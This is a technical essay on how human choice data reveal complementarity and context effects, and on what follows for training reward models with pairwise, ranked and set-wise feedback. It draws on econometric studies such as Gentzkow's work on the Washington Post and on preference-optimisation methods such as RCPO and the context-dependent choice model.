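A reward model that scores a function and its tests separately and adds the scores can't learn that the tests are worth more when the function is present. Each part contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so $G$ is zero whatever the labels are.

Suppose the two comparisons in the example are equally common. An additive model must give tests the same value in both, and the best fit is $\ln 3$, which predicts that adding tests wins 75% of the time. The table shows how often a language model would include tests if it started out equally likely to produce each of the four responses and, after training, produced them with probability proportional to $e^r$.

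| | With the interaction | With additive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a function | 90% | 75% |
| Responses without a function | 60% | 75% |

Under the additive reward, the language model omits useful tests more often and more often writes tests for a function that isn't there.

Additive scores also reward repetition. Suppose two versions of the same function each beat the plain explanation 80% of the time, but annotators are indifferent between one version and both. The interaction is $-\ln 4$, or about −1.39, which cancels the value of the second version. A model that adds separate scores would count the second version's value in full.

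Suppose a two-step proof is worth 1 if both steps are sound and 0 otherwise. The additive score with the smallest squared error is 0.75 for two sound steps, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for none. It therefore gives partial credit for one sound step, although a proof with one sound step is worth no more than a proof with none.

In reinforcement learning, a trajectory's total reward is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps. This sum can still capture interactions between parts, because each step's reward can depend on the current state. If the state records that the function exists, writing tests can receive a higher reward than it would otherwise. The interaction disappears only if the model scores each step without this information. A weighted sum of features can also capture the interaction if it includes a feature for having both parts. But the developer must know which combinations to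 include, and ten parts already form 45 pairs.

The same problem arises when an interface shows several responses together and a reward model scores them one by one. A user might take the function from one response and the tests from another. Adding the two scores leaves out the extra value of having both parts. Using only the higher score is worse, because it gives the lower-scored response no value. A developer could learn the value of the combination by asking people to compare whole sets of responses.

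### How shared tastes can look like complementarity

A developer who assigns comparisons controls which combinations annotators see. Data on what people choose for themselves are harder to interpret, because people who like one item in a combination often like the other too.

Suppose half of a population reads each of a newspaper's two editions, print and online, on 80% of days, and the other half reads each on 20% of days. For each person, reading one edition doesn't affect whether they read the other. On an average day, 34% of people read both editions, 34% read neither, and 16% read each edition alone. A softmax model that treats everyone as identical gives an interaction of $\ln\big(0.34^2/0.16^2\big)$, or about 1.5, even though improving the online edition wouldn't attract any more print readers.

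Gentzkow's data on the *Washington Post* and its website, the post.com, have this problem. His working paper, later published as *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (2007), used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington DC area between March 2000 and February 2003. The survey asked which papers they had read in the last 24 hours and in the last five weekdays.

| Editions of the *Post* read | Last 24 hours | Last five weekdays |
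|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,771 | 6,012 |
| Online only | 622 | 680 |
| Print only | 5,829 | 7,203 |
| Both | 877 | 2,204 |

Over 24 hours, 59% of online readers also read the print edition, compared with 40% of everyone else. Applying the softmax formula to these counts gives an interaction of about 0.75, so the editions look like complements. But when Gentzkow controlled for age, education, income, political party and other characteristics, the correlation between reading the two editions fell by about two thirds. This suggested that differences in taste explained much of the correlation, and that differences the survey didn't measure might explain the rest.

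To separate tastes from complementarity, Gentzkow used characteristics that make the website easier to read but shouldn't affect the appeal of the print edition, such as having internet access at work. If the editions were complements, people with easier access to the website should also read more print. In an ordinary regression, people who had read the website in the last five weekdays were 5 percentage points more likely to have read the print edition. When Gentzkow used only the variation in online reading that came from these characteristics, he estimated that reading the website made people 41 points less likely to read the print edition. He warned against taking the size of the effect literally, because a linear model can predict probabilities below zero or above one. People with internet access at work might also differ in their taste for news, but adding detailed controls for industry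 and occupation increased the estimated reduction to 46 points.

The timing of reading also helps distinguish complements from substitutes. Someone for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others. A keen reader who treats them as substitutes also reads both often, but is more likely to alternate between them. The survey didn't follow people day by day, but comparing their answers about a 24-hour period and a five-weekday period gives some of the same information.

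Gentzkow's full model uses both kinds of evidence. It also includes the *Washington Times*, lets each person's tastes for the three papers be correlated, and allows for major news days, when all the papers become more attractive. The estimated interaction between the two editions of the *Post* is −1.29 (standard error 0.23), so they are substitutes. Gentzkow then used this model and two simpler ones to estimate how introducing the website had affected the print edition.

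| Differences in taste included | Change in daily print readers | Change in annual print profit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and unmeasured | −26,822 | −$5.5 million |
| Measured only | +25,655 | +$5.2 million |
| None | +51,897 | +$10.6 million |

Controlling for what the survey measured halved the website's apparent benefit to the print edition. Only the model that allowed for unmeasured differences between readers showed a loss, of about 1.5% of the print edition's readers. Without the website, 27% of those who had read only the website would have switched to the print edition alone, and 69% would have read none of the three papers.

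The evidence is weaker for the two print papers. Gentzkow had no characteristic that made one of them more attractive without affecting the other, and the estimated interaction between them, 0.08, is much smaller than its standard error of 0.25. He also noted that the model's assumed form matters more here than it would with richer data, partly because prices hardly varied.

Differences in taste between annotators are less of a problem in the direct comparisons of code and tests. If each annotator values tests equally with and without the function, annotators should choose the option with tests equally often in both comparisons, however much their tastes differ. So if the same or similar annotators make both comparisons, differences in taste can't explain a gap between 90% and 60%.

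Differences among annotators can mislead a developer who compares every response with the plain explanation. Suppose half of annotators don't care about the function or the tests, the other half value each at $\ln 9$, and everyone values the two together at the sum of their separate values. A response with either part beats the plain explanation 70% of the time, and a response with both beats it 74% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward then implies an interaction of −0.63. If half of annotators instead care only about the function and half only about the tests, the response with both wins 90% of the time and the apparent interaction is +0.50. In these comparisons, the parts look like substitutes when the same annotators value both, whereas shared tastes made the newspapers look like complements.

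### Definitions based only on what people take

Manzini and colleagues use no model of utility, only how often people take both items, each one alone, or neither. They apply four candidate definitions of complementarity to the five-day newspaper data, in which 13.7% of people read both editions, 44.7% read only print, 4.3% read only online and 37.3% read neither.

| Criterion | The items are complements if | Newspaper data | Result |
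|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | both × neither > print only × online only | 0.051 > 0.019 | Complements |
| Supermodularity | both + neither > 50% | 51.0% > 50% | Complements |
| Additivity | both > print only + online only | 13.7% < 49.0% | Substitutes |
| Maxmin | both > the larger of print only and online only | 13.7% < 44.7% | Independent |

Under the maxmin criterion, items are substitutes only if people take both less often than either one alone. The newspapers meet neither this condition nor the one for complements, so they count as independent.

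Manzini and colleagues prove that no criterion for complementarity can treat two items, A and B, alike and also satisfy monotonicity, duality and responsiveness. Monotonicity requires that complements remain complements when more people take both items and no more people take either one alone. Duality requires that complements become substitutes, and substitutes become complements, if people take B exactly when they previously would not have and their choices about A are unchanged. Responsiveness requires that items can be substitutes even when very few people take either of them.

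The correlation criterion fails monotonicity. Suppose 30% of people take both items, 20% take only the first, 20% take only the second and 30% take neither. The items are complements because the product of the "both" and "neither" shares, 0.09, exceeds the product of the two single-item shares, 0.04. If 25% of all people switch from neither to both, the first product falls to 0.0275 and the items become substitutes.

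Under a softmax rule with two items, the correlation criterion agrees with the sign of $G$ at any noise level. With more items, the noise level can affect the result. A different choice process can also change what the criterion means. Manzini and colleagues consider people who sometimes overlook an alternative but choose their favourite among those they notice. If they notice each alternative often enough, the items count as complements unless people rank the bundle below both single items, so items can count as complements even when people prefer one of them alone to the bundle.

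Iaria and Wang (2020) defend the correlation criterion in *Inferring Complementarity from Correlations Rather than Structural Estimation*. In the example above, the softmax interaction falls from 0.81 to −0.37, so the change can't come only from the items becoming more attractive. If $G$ is the same for every dataset, the problem disappears. Iaria and Wang prove a similar result for small changes in a broader class of models, including some in which people differ in both tastes and interactions.

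They also work out what the correlation reveals when tastes differ. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be one person's probabilities of taking A and B, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be their averages over the population. If each person follows a softmax rule, Iaria and Wang's conditions combine into

$$P(AB) - Q_A Q_B = \frac{\partial Q_A}{\partial b} + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

The left side is positive when people take the two items together more often than they would if the choices were independent. The first term on the right is the effect of improving B on how many people take A, and the second is the covariance due to differences between people. In the example of keen and less keen readers, the left side is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. This all comes from the covariance term, so improving one edition has no effect on how many people take the other.

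The items must be substitutes if the left side is negative and the covariance positive, and complements if the left side is positive and the covariance negative. Iaria and Wang use repeated purchases to find the sign of the covariance. They measure how often each person buys each product in periods or places with similar market shares, then check whether people who often buy one also tend to buy the other. This doesn't require estimating a full demand model, but it needs many observations of each person.

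The method would probably not settle the newspaper case. People read the two editions together more often than chance would predict, and Gentzkow estimated that their underlying tastes for the two were positively correlated. When both correlations are positive, the effect of one edition on the other could be positive or negative. Iaria and Wang prefer a full demand model when researchers can estimate one, because it also measures how strong the effect is.

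*Semiparametric Identification and Estimation of Substitution Patterns* (Rui Wang, 2021) shows how to find the sign of the interaction without assuming a particular noise distribution. The method compares choices over time and assumes that the distribution of each person's noise stays the same. If both items become more attractive but fewer people take one of them, the items must be substitutes, because more people would have taken both if they were complements. In simulations, Wang's estimator remained reliable, while one that assumed the wrong noise distribution performed poorly. Using weekly sales data from American shops, Wang found that cigarettes and e-cigarettes are substitutes on average, although the paper cites a 2019 study that suggests they are complements.

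A developer could apply the same reasoning to records of which suggestions programmers keep. If a new version of a coding assistant writes better functions and better tests, but programmers keep fewer of the tests, those programmers treat functions and tests as substitutes. This holds only if the programmers and their tasks are otherwise similar before and after the change.

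## What set-wise human feedback adds

Set-wise feedback consists of human judgments about three or more responses shown together, or about whole sets of responses. It can provide choices from menus of more than two responses, which pairwise comparisons can't. But complementarity is a change in how often people choose one response when another improves or joins the menu, so feedback on a single menu of any size can't reveal it.

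### Why one menu is not enough

Suppose 1,000 annotators see the same three responses, and 115 choose A, 115 choose B and 770 choose C. The model with a hidden fourth option predicts these shares, and in that model adding B raises A's share from 9.1% to 11.5%. A softmax rule that gives C a reward 1.90 higher than the others predicts the same shares, but under it adding B lowers A's share from 13.0% to 11.5%. Both models fit the data because the data include no choices made without B.

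Full rankings of the same menu don't solve the problem. The proportions of annotators who give each ranking form a distribution over rankings, so they always fit some random utility model.

A test needs at least two menus that differ in one respect. The developer can leave B out of one menu, or include B in both and improve it in one. Under a random utility model, adding or improving B can't raise A's share of choices. The developer should assign annotators to menus at random, so that both groups have the same mix of tastes, and should shuffle the order of the responses.

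### What each format can show

In the simplest format, each annotator picks a favourite from a menu of $k$ responses. The share of annotators who pick each response, together with choices from smaller menus, is enough to test regularity.

Rankings, or ordered lists of the top few responses, also show what people think of the responses they didn't put first, which allows a stricter test. In a random utility model, annotators rank responses by utility plus noise that doesn't depend on the menu, so the share who rank A above C in a menu of three must equal the share who choose A over C from a pair. If 9% choose A from the pair but 13% rank A above C when B is present, no such model fits, even if adding B reduces the share who put A first. But complementarity need not be the cause, because annotators who find longer lists tiring and sometimes rank at random would push every such rate towards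 50%.

A developer can also let annotators tick every response they would accept. Someone who prefers A to B but finds both useless can leave both unticked, whereas a pairwise label would record only the preference. Acceptance rates also don't have to sum to one, so adding B could raise the rate for every other response at once. Ticks from a single menu show which responses people accept together, but this can happen because the same tastes favor both responses, as with the two editions of the *Washington Post*. To learn whether B makes A more acceptable, the developer still has to add, remove or improve B.

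Choices between whole sets can measure two different things. If the annotator receives everything in the chosen set, they measure bundle complementarity, such as the extra value of having both a function and its tests. If the annotator will later pick one response from the chosen set, they concern the value of a menu, which the choice welfare function $w$ describes. In the model with the hidden option, adding B raises $w$ by 0.10 when the menu contains only C and by 0.17 when it contains A and C. This larger increase when A is present is how complementarity appears in $w$. But testing for complementarity this way works only if annotators value menus as the model assumes, and few people would turn down an extra option they can ignore.

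The most direct format shows people responses A and C, with and without a third response, B. B may make people more likely to choose A only because it gives them evidence about C. To check this, the developer can ask another group to read B and then choose between A and C alone. As with the camera review, a benefit that comes from evidence should remain when people can't choose B.

### How many choices a test needs

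Suppose A's share is 1/11 (about 0.091) without B and 1.5/13 (about 0.115) with B, and different annotators see each menu. The number of choices needed from each menu is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $z_1 = 1.96$ for a two-sided test at 5% significance and $z_2 = 0.84$ for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result is $7.85 \times 0.1847 / 0.000599$, or about 2,420 choices per menu. About 1,900 are enough for a one-sided test, which suits the question because random utility models forbid only a rise.

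Improving B is a much less sensitive test than adding it. In the same model, raising B's utility from 0 to $\ln 2$ moves A's share only from 11.5% to 11.8%, and a two-sided test would need about 174,000 choices per menu to detect that. Asking people to choose between menus is also inefficient. If people compared menus by applying Bradley-Terry to $w$, they would prefer the menu with B 52.4% of the time when A is absent and 54.2% when A is present. Telling those rates apart would take about 12,000 choices for each comparison.

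The number of human choices needed to test regularity rises quickly with the number of responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Each triple allows six checks, because either member of each of its three pairs might become more likely to be chosen when the third response is added. With 720 checks at 5% significance, a developer could expect up to 36 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would take about 6,700 choices per menu, or 1.1 million for the ten responses to one prompt.

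Spreading the choices over many prompts is far cheaper. For each of about 2,400 prompts, the developer could write the same kinds of responses, such as a thorough summary, a brief one and an inferior copy of the thorough one. One annotator would choose between the thorough and brief summaries, and another would choose among all three. If the thorough summary's average share is higher when the inferior copy is included, regularity must fail for at least some prompts. The test wouldn't show which ones, and it could miss effects that go in opposite directions on different prompts.

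Methods that save effort on pairwise comparisons may not help find complementarity. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated annotators who compared 100 items, each with a fixed true value. They report that their adaptive method estimated the values at least as well as comparing all 4,950 pairs, with about a ninth as many comparisons. It favours pairs in which either item is about equally likely to win, because a lopsided comparison reveals little about the values. But in the hidden-option model with A and B equally good, adding B helps A only if C beats A more than 75% of the time. A developer who chose triples by the same principle would therefore tend to skip those in which complementarity arises.

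### Richer data with the same choice model

Feedback on larger menus doesn't change what a reward model can represent unless the choice model changes too. Developers often reduce such feedback to pairs before training. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of several responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and converted each ranking into all the pairs it contained (Tang and Feng, *Beyond Pairwise*, 2025). Many academic studies score several responses and keep only the highest and lowest.

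Splitting feedback into pairs discards the menu, the set of options annotators chose from. Suppose annotators follow the model with the hidden option. When they see only A and C, they choose A 9.1% of the time. When they choose from all three, A wins 1.5 times for every 10 wins by C, so A wins 13.0% of the A–C pairs that a developer extracts from those choices. The gap between these rates suggests that B's presence matters, but pooling the two sets of pairs leaves a single average, after which the difference looks like ordinary disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the candidate outputs that annotators see as part of "ballot design", along with their instructions, so by that standard a dataset without the menus is missing part of the question people answered.

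The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the softmax rule to rankings, uses the whole menu but still makes responses substitutes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in 2023 that, if people really follow Plackett-Luce, fitting that model and splitting the rankings into pairs to fit Bradley-Terry both lead to the right rewards as data accumulate, but fitting Plackett-Luce gives more precise estimates. The gain can be small. For three equally good responses, splitting the rankings increases the variance of an estimated reward difference by only about 4%.

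Under the same assumptions, a ranking of three responses gives as much information about the rewards as 2.3 separate labels on random pairs, and a choice of favourite from three gives as much as 1.3. A ranking of three yields three pairs, but they are not independent, so a developer who treats them as independent will understate the variance by a quarter.

### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

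Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), models choices from the whole menu. As in DPO, the language model being trained supplies an implicit reward for each response. RCPO puts these rewards into a choice model for the menu and trains the language model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The framework accepts any choice model that depends only on the rewards in the menu and has a likelihood that is easy to optimise. It could therefore use the model with the hidden option, if a developer specified which responses share that option.

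Tang and Feng tried two choice models, neither of which allows complementarity. One is the softmax rule, with Plackett-Luce for ordered lists. The other, called Mallows-RMJ, assumes a central ranking of all the responses and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The probability of choosing response $y$ from menu $S$ is

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{\,d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

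where $d$ is the number of responses in the menu that the central ranking places above $y$, and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when people agree less. If $\phi$ is one half, three responses get 57%, 29% and 14% of the choices, however far apart their rewards are.

Tang and Feng derive this formula from a probability distribution over rankings, so it is a random utility model for any given rewards. The formula also shows that responses are substitutes. A new response increases the denominator, and if it ranks above $y$ it also increases $d$, so $y$ loses share either way. Improving a response already in the menu can only move others down the central ranking.

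The count $d$ jumps when two responses swap places, so Tang and Feng train with a smooth approximation to it. If someone turned the smoothed scores back into probabilities, however, one response could gain slightly as the rewards of two others became equal. With $\phi$ at one half and rewards of 10, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, raising B's reward to 1 would lift A's probability from 58.3% to 58.6%. This gain comes from the approximation, not from how people choose.

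Tang and Feng generated several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and fine-tuned three open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of comparisons won. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo, and its length-controlled rate adjusts for longer answers' tendency to win. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical prompts with those of an older GPT-4. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the comparisons.

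| Method | Feedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO) | Pairs | 44.15 | 38.84 | 33.5 |
| RCPO, softmax | Single best | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 |
| RCPO, softmax | Top two | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 |
| RCPO, Mallows-RMJ | Pairs | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 |
| RCPO, Mallows-RMJ | Single best | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 |
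| RCPO, Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 |

Tang and Feng conclude that RCPO consistently outperforms competitive baselines. They count DPO and SimPO as special cases of their framework, so their main comparison is with IPO, the strongest method outside it. The best version of RCPO beats IPO by 4.0 points on the length-controlled rate, 19.5 on the raw rate and 6.2 on Arena-Hard.

The comparison with DPO is more informative about feedback formats, because DPO and the softmax version of RCPO share a choice model. Moving from pairs to a single best response raised the raw rate by almost 8 points but left the length-controlled rate unchanged, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. Top-two feedback added nothing more under softmax. Changing the choice model while keeping pairwise data raised the raw rate by 8.5 points, about as much as the richer feedback did. On Gemma-2-9B-it,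 the best version of RCPO beat DPO by 3.7 points on the raw rate but trailed it by 2.4 points on the length-controlled rate. The difference on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error.

These experiments can't show whether complementarity matters, because a reward model supplied the feedback. It scored each response separately, so no response could make another more attractive.

### Hidden types of annotator

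Choices from three responses can also reveal differences between annotators that pairwise choices do not. Raheja and Pochhi credit this finding to Qin and colleagues, but the argument they summarise appears in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024). The part of the argument showing that choices from three responses can reveal these differences comes from a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for economic choice data.

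Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each annotator follows a softmax rule and that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that differ between annotators. Each annotator supplies one label. Their proof for pairs is a counterexample in which half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

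A third response distinguishes these explanations. Suppose a short, a medium and a long summary score −1, 0 and 1 on length, and half of annotators give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it a weight of −2.

| Population | Any pair | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite tastes | 50–50 | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

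People with strong tastes in either direction avoid the medium summary, so it does badly in the menu of three even though it ties with each rival in a pair. Fox and colleagues' theorem extends this idea to almost any distribution of weights. If each person picks one favourite out of three, their choices are enough to identify the distribution as the number of people grows. The theorem assumes that the features vary freely around zero, the menus are independent of people's tastes, and very large weights are rare enough.

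Pairs can also work if the developer collects enough of them from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be determined from their choice probabilities for as many suitably varied pairs as there are features. But estimating each probability takes more than one label, and a realistic reward model has thousands of features, so each person would have to give a huge number of labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without knowing who gave which label, no estimator in the broad class that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover even how much the reward difference between two responses varies across users.

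Preferences that are identifiable in theory can still be hard to estimate accurately in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once from either two or three phrases. Their algorithm sorts users into types and trains a language model for each type. With choices from three phrases, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% with choices from two. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%.

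The theorem also assumes that each person follows the same softmax rule in every menu, an assumption that complementarity would violate. The method infers types from how choices depart from a single softmax rule. A mixture of softmax rules is a random utility model, so it can't reproduce a rise in A's share from 9.1% to 11.5% when B joins the menu. If annotators behaved that way, the method would still return the best-fitting mixture of types, some of which might not exist. To learn about both types and menu effects, a developer needs to observe menus of different sizes, and preferably several choices from each person.

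Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that pairs can't reveal the true types and pursue a more modest goal. They train several weighted reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer one matches the share of annotators who do. They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions can bring the average squared error down to $\varepsilon$. Finding a set with no error is computationally intractable in general, even when the developer knows the exact share for every pair.

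Such a set of reward functions is a distribution over rankings, so responses are substitutes under it. Matching the choice rates for every pair also does not determine the rates for larger menus. In the earlier example, the same pairwise rates were consistent with C being chosen in anywhere from 82% to 91% of the three-way choices.

### Near-duplicate responses

Larger menus also let near-duplicates split the vote, as in the Oppenheimer experiment. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer concise explanations, 40% prefer verbose ones, and everyone is indifferent between explanations in their preferred style. If a menu contains two concise explanations and a verbose one, each concise explanation gets 30% of the choices and the verbose one gets 40%. A softmax fit then gives the verbose explanation a higher reward than either concise one, by $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29. With one explanation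 of each style, the fit gives the verbose one a lower reward, by $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41, which matches the majority's preference.

This reversal involves no complementarity. The verbose explanation gets 40% whether the set contains one concise explanation or two, so the second concise explanation takes all its share from the first. The two concise explanations are near-duplicates and extremely close substitutes.

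Xu and colleagues work out when the reversal occurs if a language model writes the menus at random. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that it writes a concise response and $k$ the size of the menu. As data accumulate, training favours the verbose style if the share of people who prefer concise responses is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

If the two styles had equal rewards, a softmax rule would predict that, in menus containing both, people choose the concise style at a rate equal to its average share of the responses. A style that people choose less often than its share therefore gets a lower reward than the other. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the language model writes concise responses 80% of the time.

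| Responses in the menu | Majority that the concise style needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

When 60% of people prefer concise responses, the two styles tie in menus of three, and the verbose style comes out ahead in larger menus. A language model that already writes mostly in the style most people prefer makes the problem worse, because it fills the menus with responses that split the vote.

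Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice from a larger menu into pairs might be more robust, though they warn that it may have other flaws. In their example, it doesn't help. Suppose a developer records the chosen response as beating each of the others. Someone who chooses a concise explanation then provides one win for concise over verbose, but someone who chooses the verbose one provides two wins for verbose over concise. The verbose style gets 0.8 wins for every 0.6 wins by the concise style, the same four-to-three ratio as before.

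Full rankings work better. The table shows the fitted reward of the verbose explanation minus that of a concise one, assuming people rank explanations of the same style at random.

| Feedback and method | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|
| One of each style, Bradley-Terry | −0.41 |
| Best of three, softmax | +0.29 |
| Best of three split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | +0.29 |
| Ranking of three split into pairs, Bradley-Terry | −0.41 |
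| Ranking of three, Plackett-Luce | −0.69 |

A ranking shows that people who like concise explanations put both concise ones above the verbose one, whereas a single favourite does not. InstructGPT splits full rankings into pairs, which avoids this particular error but discards the evidence needed to detect complementarity.

Pairwise data don't remove every problem with duplicates. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which trains a language model to produce responses as often as people would choose them, by treating the log of each response's probability as its reward. If there are ten concise responses and ten verbose ones, the model learns to be concise 60% of the time, as intended. With 100 verbose responses this falls to 13%, and with 1,000 to 1.5%, even if annotators only compare pairs. The method fits the ratio between any two responses correctly, but the probabilities of the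 many verbose responses add up. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers in real systems, because there are more ways to write them.

Ordinary reward models fitted to pairs have a milder version of the problem. Bradley-Terry gives the three responses in the two-thirds cycle the same reward. If the developer adds an exact copy of C and compares every pair equally often, B gets the highest reward, because B usually beats C and is now compared with both copies.

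*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that adding near-copies of responses should barely change the learned rewards. It shows that the standard method fails this requirement and that a version that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours meets it. In the cycle, giving half weight to both C and its copy restores the tie.

The remedy assumes that similar responses are redundant. That is true of two versions of the same concise explanation. But the long and brief answers that recommend the same database are also similar, and a better argument in one might lead more people to choose the other. A developer can't tell from similarity alone which case applies, and would have to show annotators the brief answer and its rival both with and without the long answer to find out.

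## Context-dependent choice models and the evidence from human choices

A softmax model can't represent a rise in the brief answer's share when the long database answer is added, even if a developer fits it to choices made both with and without the long answer. Some other models can, because they let a response's utility depend on the rest of the menu. These models need more data than softmax, and the extra data is only worth collecting if people's choices often depend on the menu in this way.

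### The context-dependent model

The most flexible model, universal logit, gives every alternative a separate utility in each menu and applies the softmax rule within that menu. It fits any choices, because each utility can be the logarithm of the observed choice probability. With ten alternatives it has 4,097 free parameters, compared with nine for the softmax rule, and choices from one menu can't be used to predict choices from another.

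Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a compromise, which they call the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). It has a number $u_{ij}$ for each ordered pair of alternatives, which measures how the presence of $j$ affects the utility of $i$. An alternative's utility in a menu $M$ is the sum of the effects of everything else there, and choices follow the softmax rule:

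$$P(i \mid M) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{j \in M \setminus i} u_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k \in M} \exp\big(\sum_{j \in M \setminus k} u_{kj}\big)}$$

A model of $n$ alternatives has $n(n-1)$ pair effects. Adding the same constant to all of them does not change the choice probabilities, so the model has $n(n-1)-1$ free parameters, or 89 for ten alternatives. The softmax rule is the special case in which $u_{ij} = -r_j$ for every $i$, so each alternative affects all the others equally.

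In the earlier example, people choose C over either A or B ten times out of eleven. The table gives pair effects for two of the populations that make those choices.

| Pair effect | Softmax rule | Hidden fourth option |
|---|---|---|
| B on A, and A on B | 2.30 | 2.71 |
| C on A, and C on B | 0 | 0 |
| A on C, and B on C | 2.30 | 2.30 |

When all three options are available, the hidden-option column gives A and B a utility of 2.71 each and C a utility of 4.61. The exponentials are about 15, 15 and 100, so A gets 11.5% of the choices, as it should. Adding B to the menu of A and C multiplies the odds of A over C by $e^{u_{AB}-u_{CB}}$, which is 1.5 here and 1 under the softmax rule. A's share rises if this factor is greater than one plus the ratio of B's share to C's in the larger menu. That threshold is 1.15 here, so A's share rises.

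Despite its name, the CDM is not strictly a random utility model. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the summed utilities gives the CDM's choice probabilities within any one menu, but a random utility model also requires each alternative's utility to stay the same when the menu changes. Seshadri and colleagues give an extreme example in which people choose A 11% of the time against B alone, 11% against C alone and 80% when all three are available. No distribution over rankings can produce that increase, but the CDM fits it exactly.

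The CDM can fit any choices among three alternatives. It has five free parameters, and the three pairs and the triple supply five free probabilities. The model's main assumption, that the effects of different rivals are additive, becomes testable only with four alternatives, when there are 11 parameters for 17 free probabilities.

### What the data must include

In a menu of two, the formula reduces to

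$$P(i \mid \{i,j\}) = \sigma(u_{ij} - u_{ji})$$

Pairwise choices therefore identify only the difference between the two effects. Raising both by the same amount leaves every pairwise choice unchanged but can alter choices from larger menus. The two columns in the table differ in this way, with the effects of A and B on each other 0.41 higher in the second.

Collecting only triples doesn't solve the problem either. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size never identify the model, but that choices from all menus of two different sizes do, as long as at least one size is neither two nor the total number of alternatives. With four responses, all six pairs and all four triples are therefore enough, but replacing the triples with the full menu of four isn't, because that gives only nine free probabilities for 11 parameters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.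 With three responses, the pairs and the triple don't meet it but still identify all five parameters.

Once the model is identifiable from the data, the expected squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of choices. But a developer can rarely collect many choices for the same few responses. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by giving each alternative two short vectors, one for how it responds to other alternatives and one for how it affects them. The effect of one alternative on another is the dot product of the first's "affects" vector and the second's "responds" vector. For 120 alternatives and vectors of length two, this takes 480 parameters instead of 14,279.

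A developer who has only pairs could add a small penalty on the squares of the pair effects, which selects the smallest effects that fit. Seshadri and colleagues show that each effect is then half the log-odds for that pair, and they suggest that this may be the best one can hope for from pairs alone. If the pairs follow Bradley-Terry, the effects become $(r_i - r_j)/2$, and summing them over a menu of $k$ responses gives a softmax rule with every reward multiplied by $k/2$. In the example, the fitted model predicts that people choose C 94.1% of the time from the triple, compared with 90.9% when A is the only alternative. The penalty therefore produces a violation of regularity, even though a softmax rule fits the pair data perfectly.

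### Halo models and neural networks

Marketing researchers developed much the same model under the name halo logit, or contextual multinomial logit. It gives each alternative an intrinsic utility and adds an effect for each other alternative in the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this model with a neural network and shows that one layer of the network recovers the CDM when alternatives have no features beyond their identity.

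Features matter for reward learning because a new response has no past choices from which to estimate its pair effects. DeepHalo turns each alternative's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the menu, and uses the average to adjust each list. One layer captures the effects of single rivals, two layers add the joint effects of pairs of rivals, and so on. A weighted sum of the final list gives the alternative's utility in that menu. Zhang and colleagues contrast DeepHalo with transformer-based choice models published between 2023 and 2025, which mix interactions of every order and are therefore harder to interpret.

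A "halo effect" in these models need not involve complementarity. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their halo effect with invented market shares for Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite, in which Pepsi takes nearly all of Coke's customers but no drink gains share when another is added. A random utility model reproduces these shares exactly if half of people rank both colas above the other two drinks, the other half do the reverse, and preferences within each pair don't depend on which pair a person ranks first.

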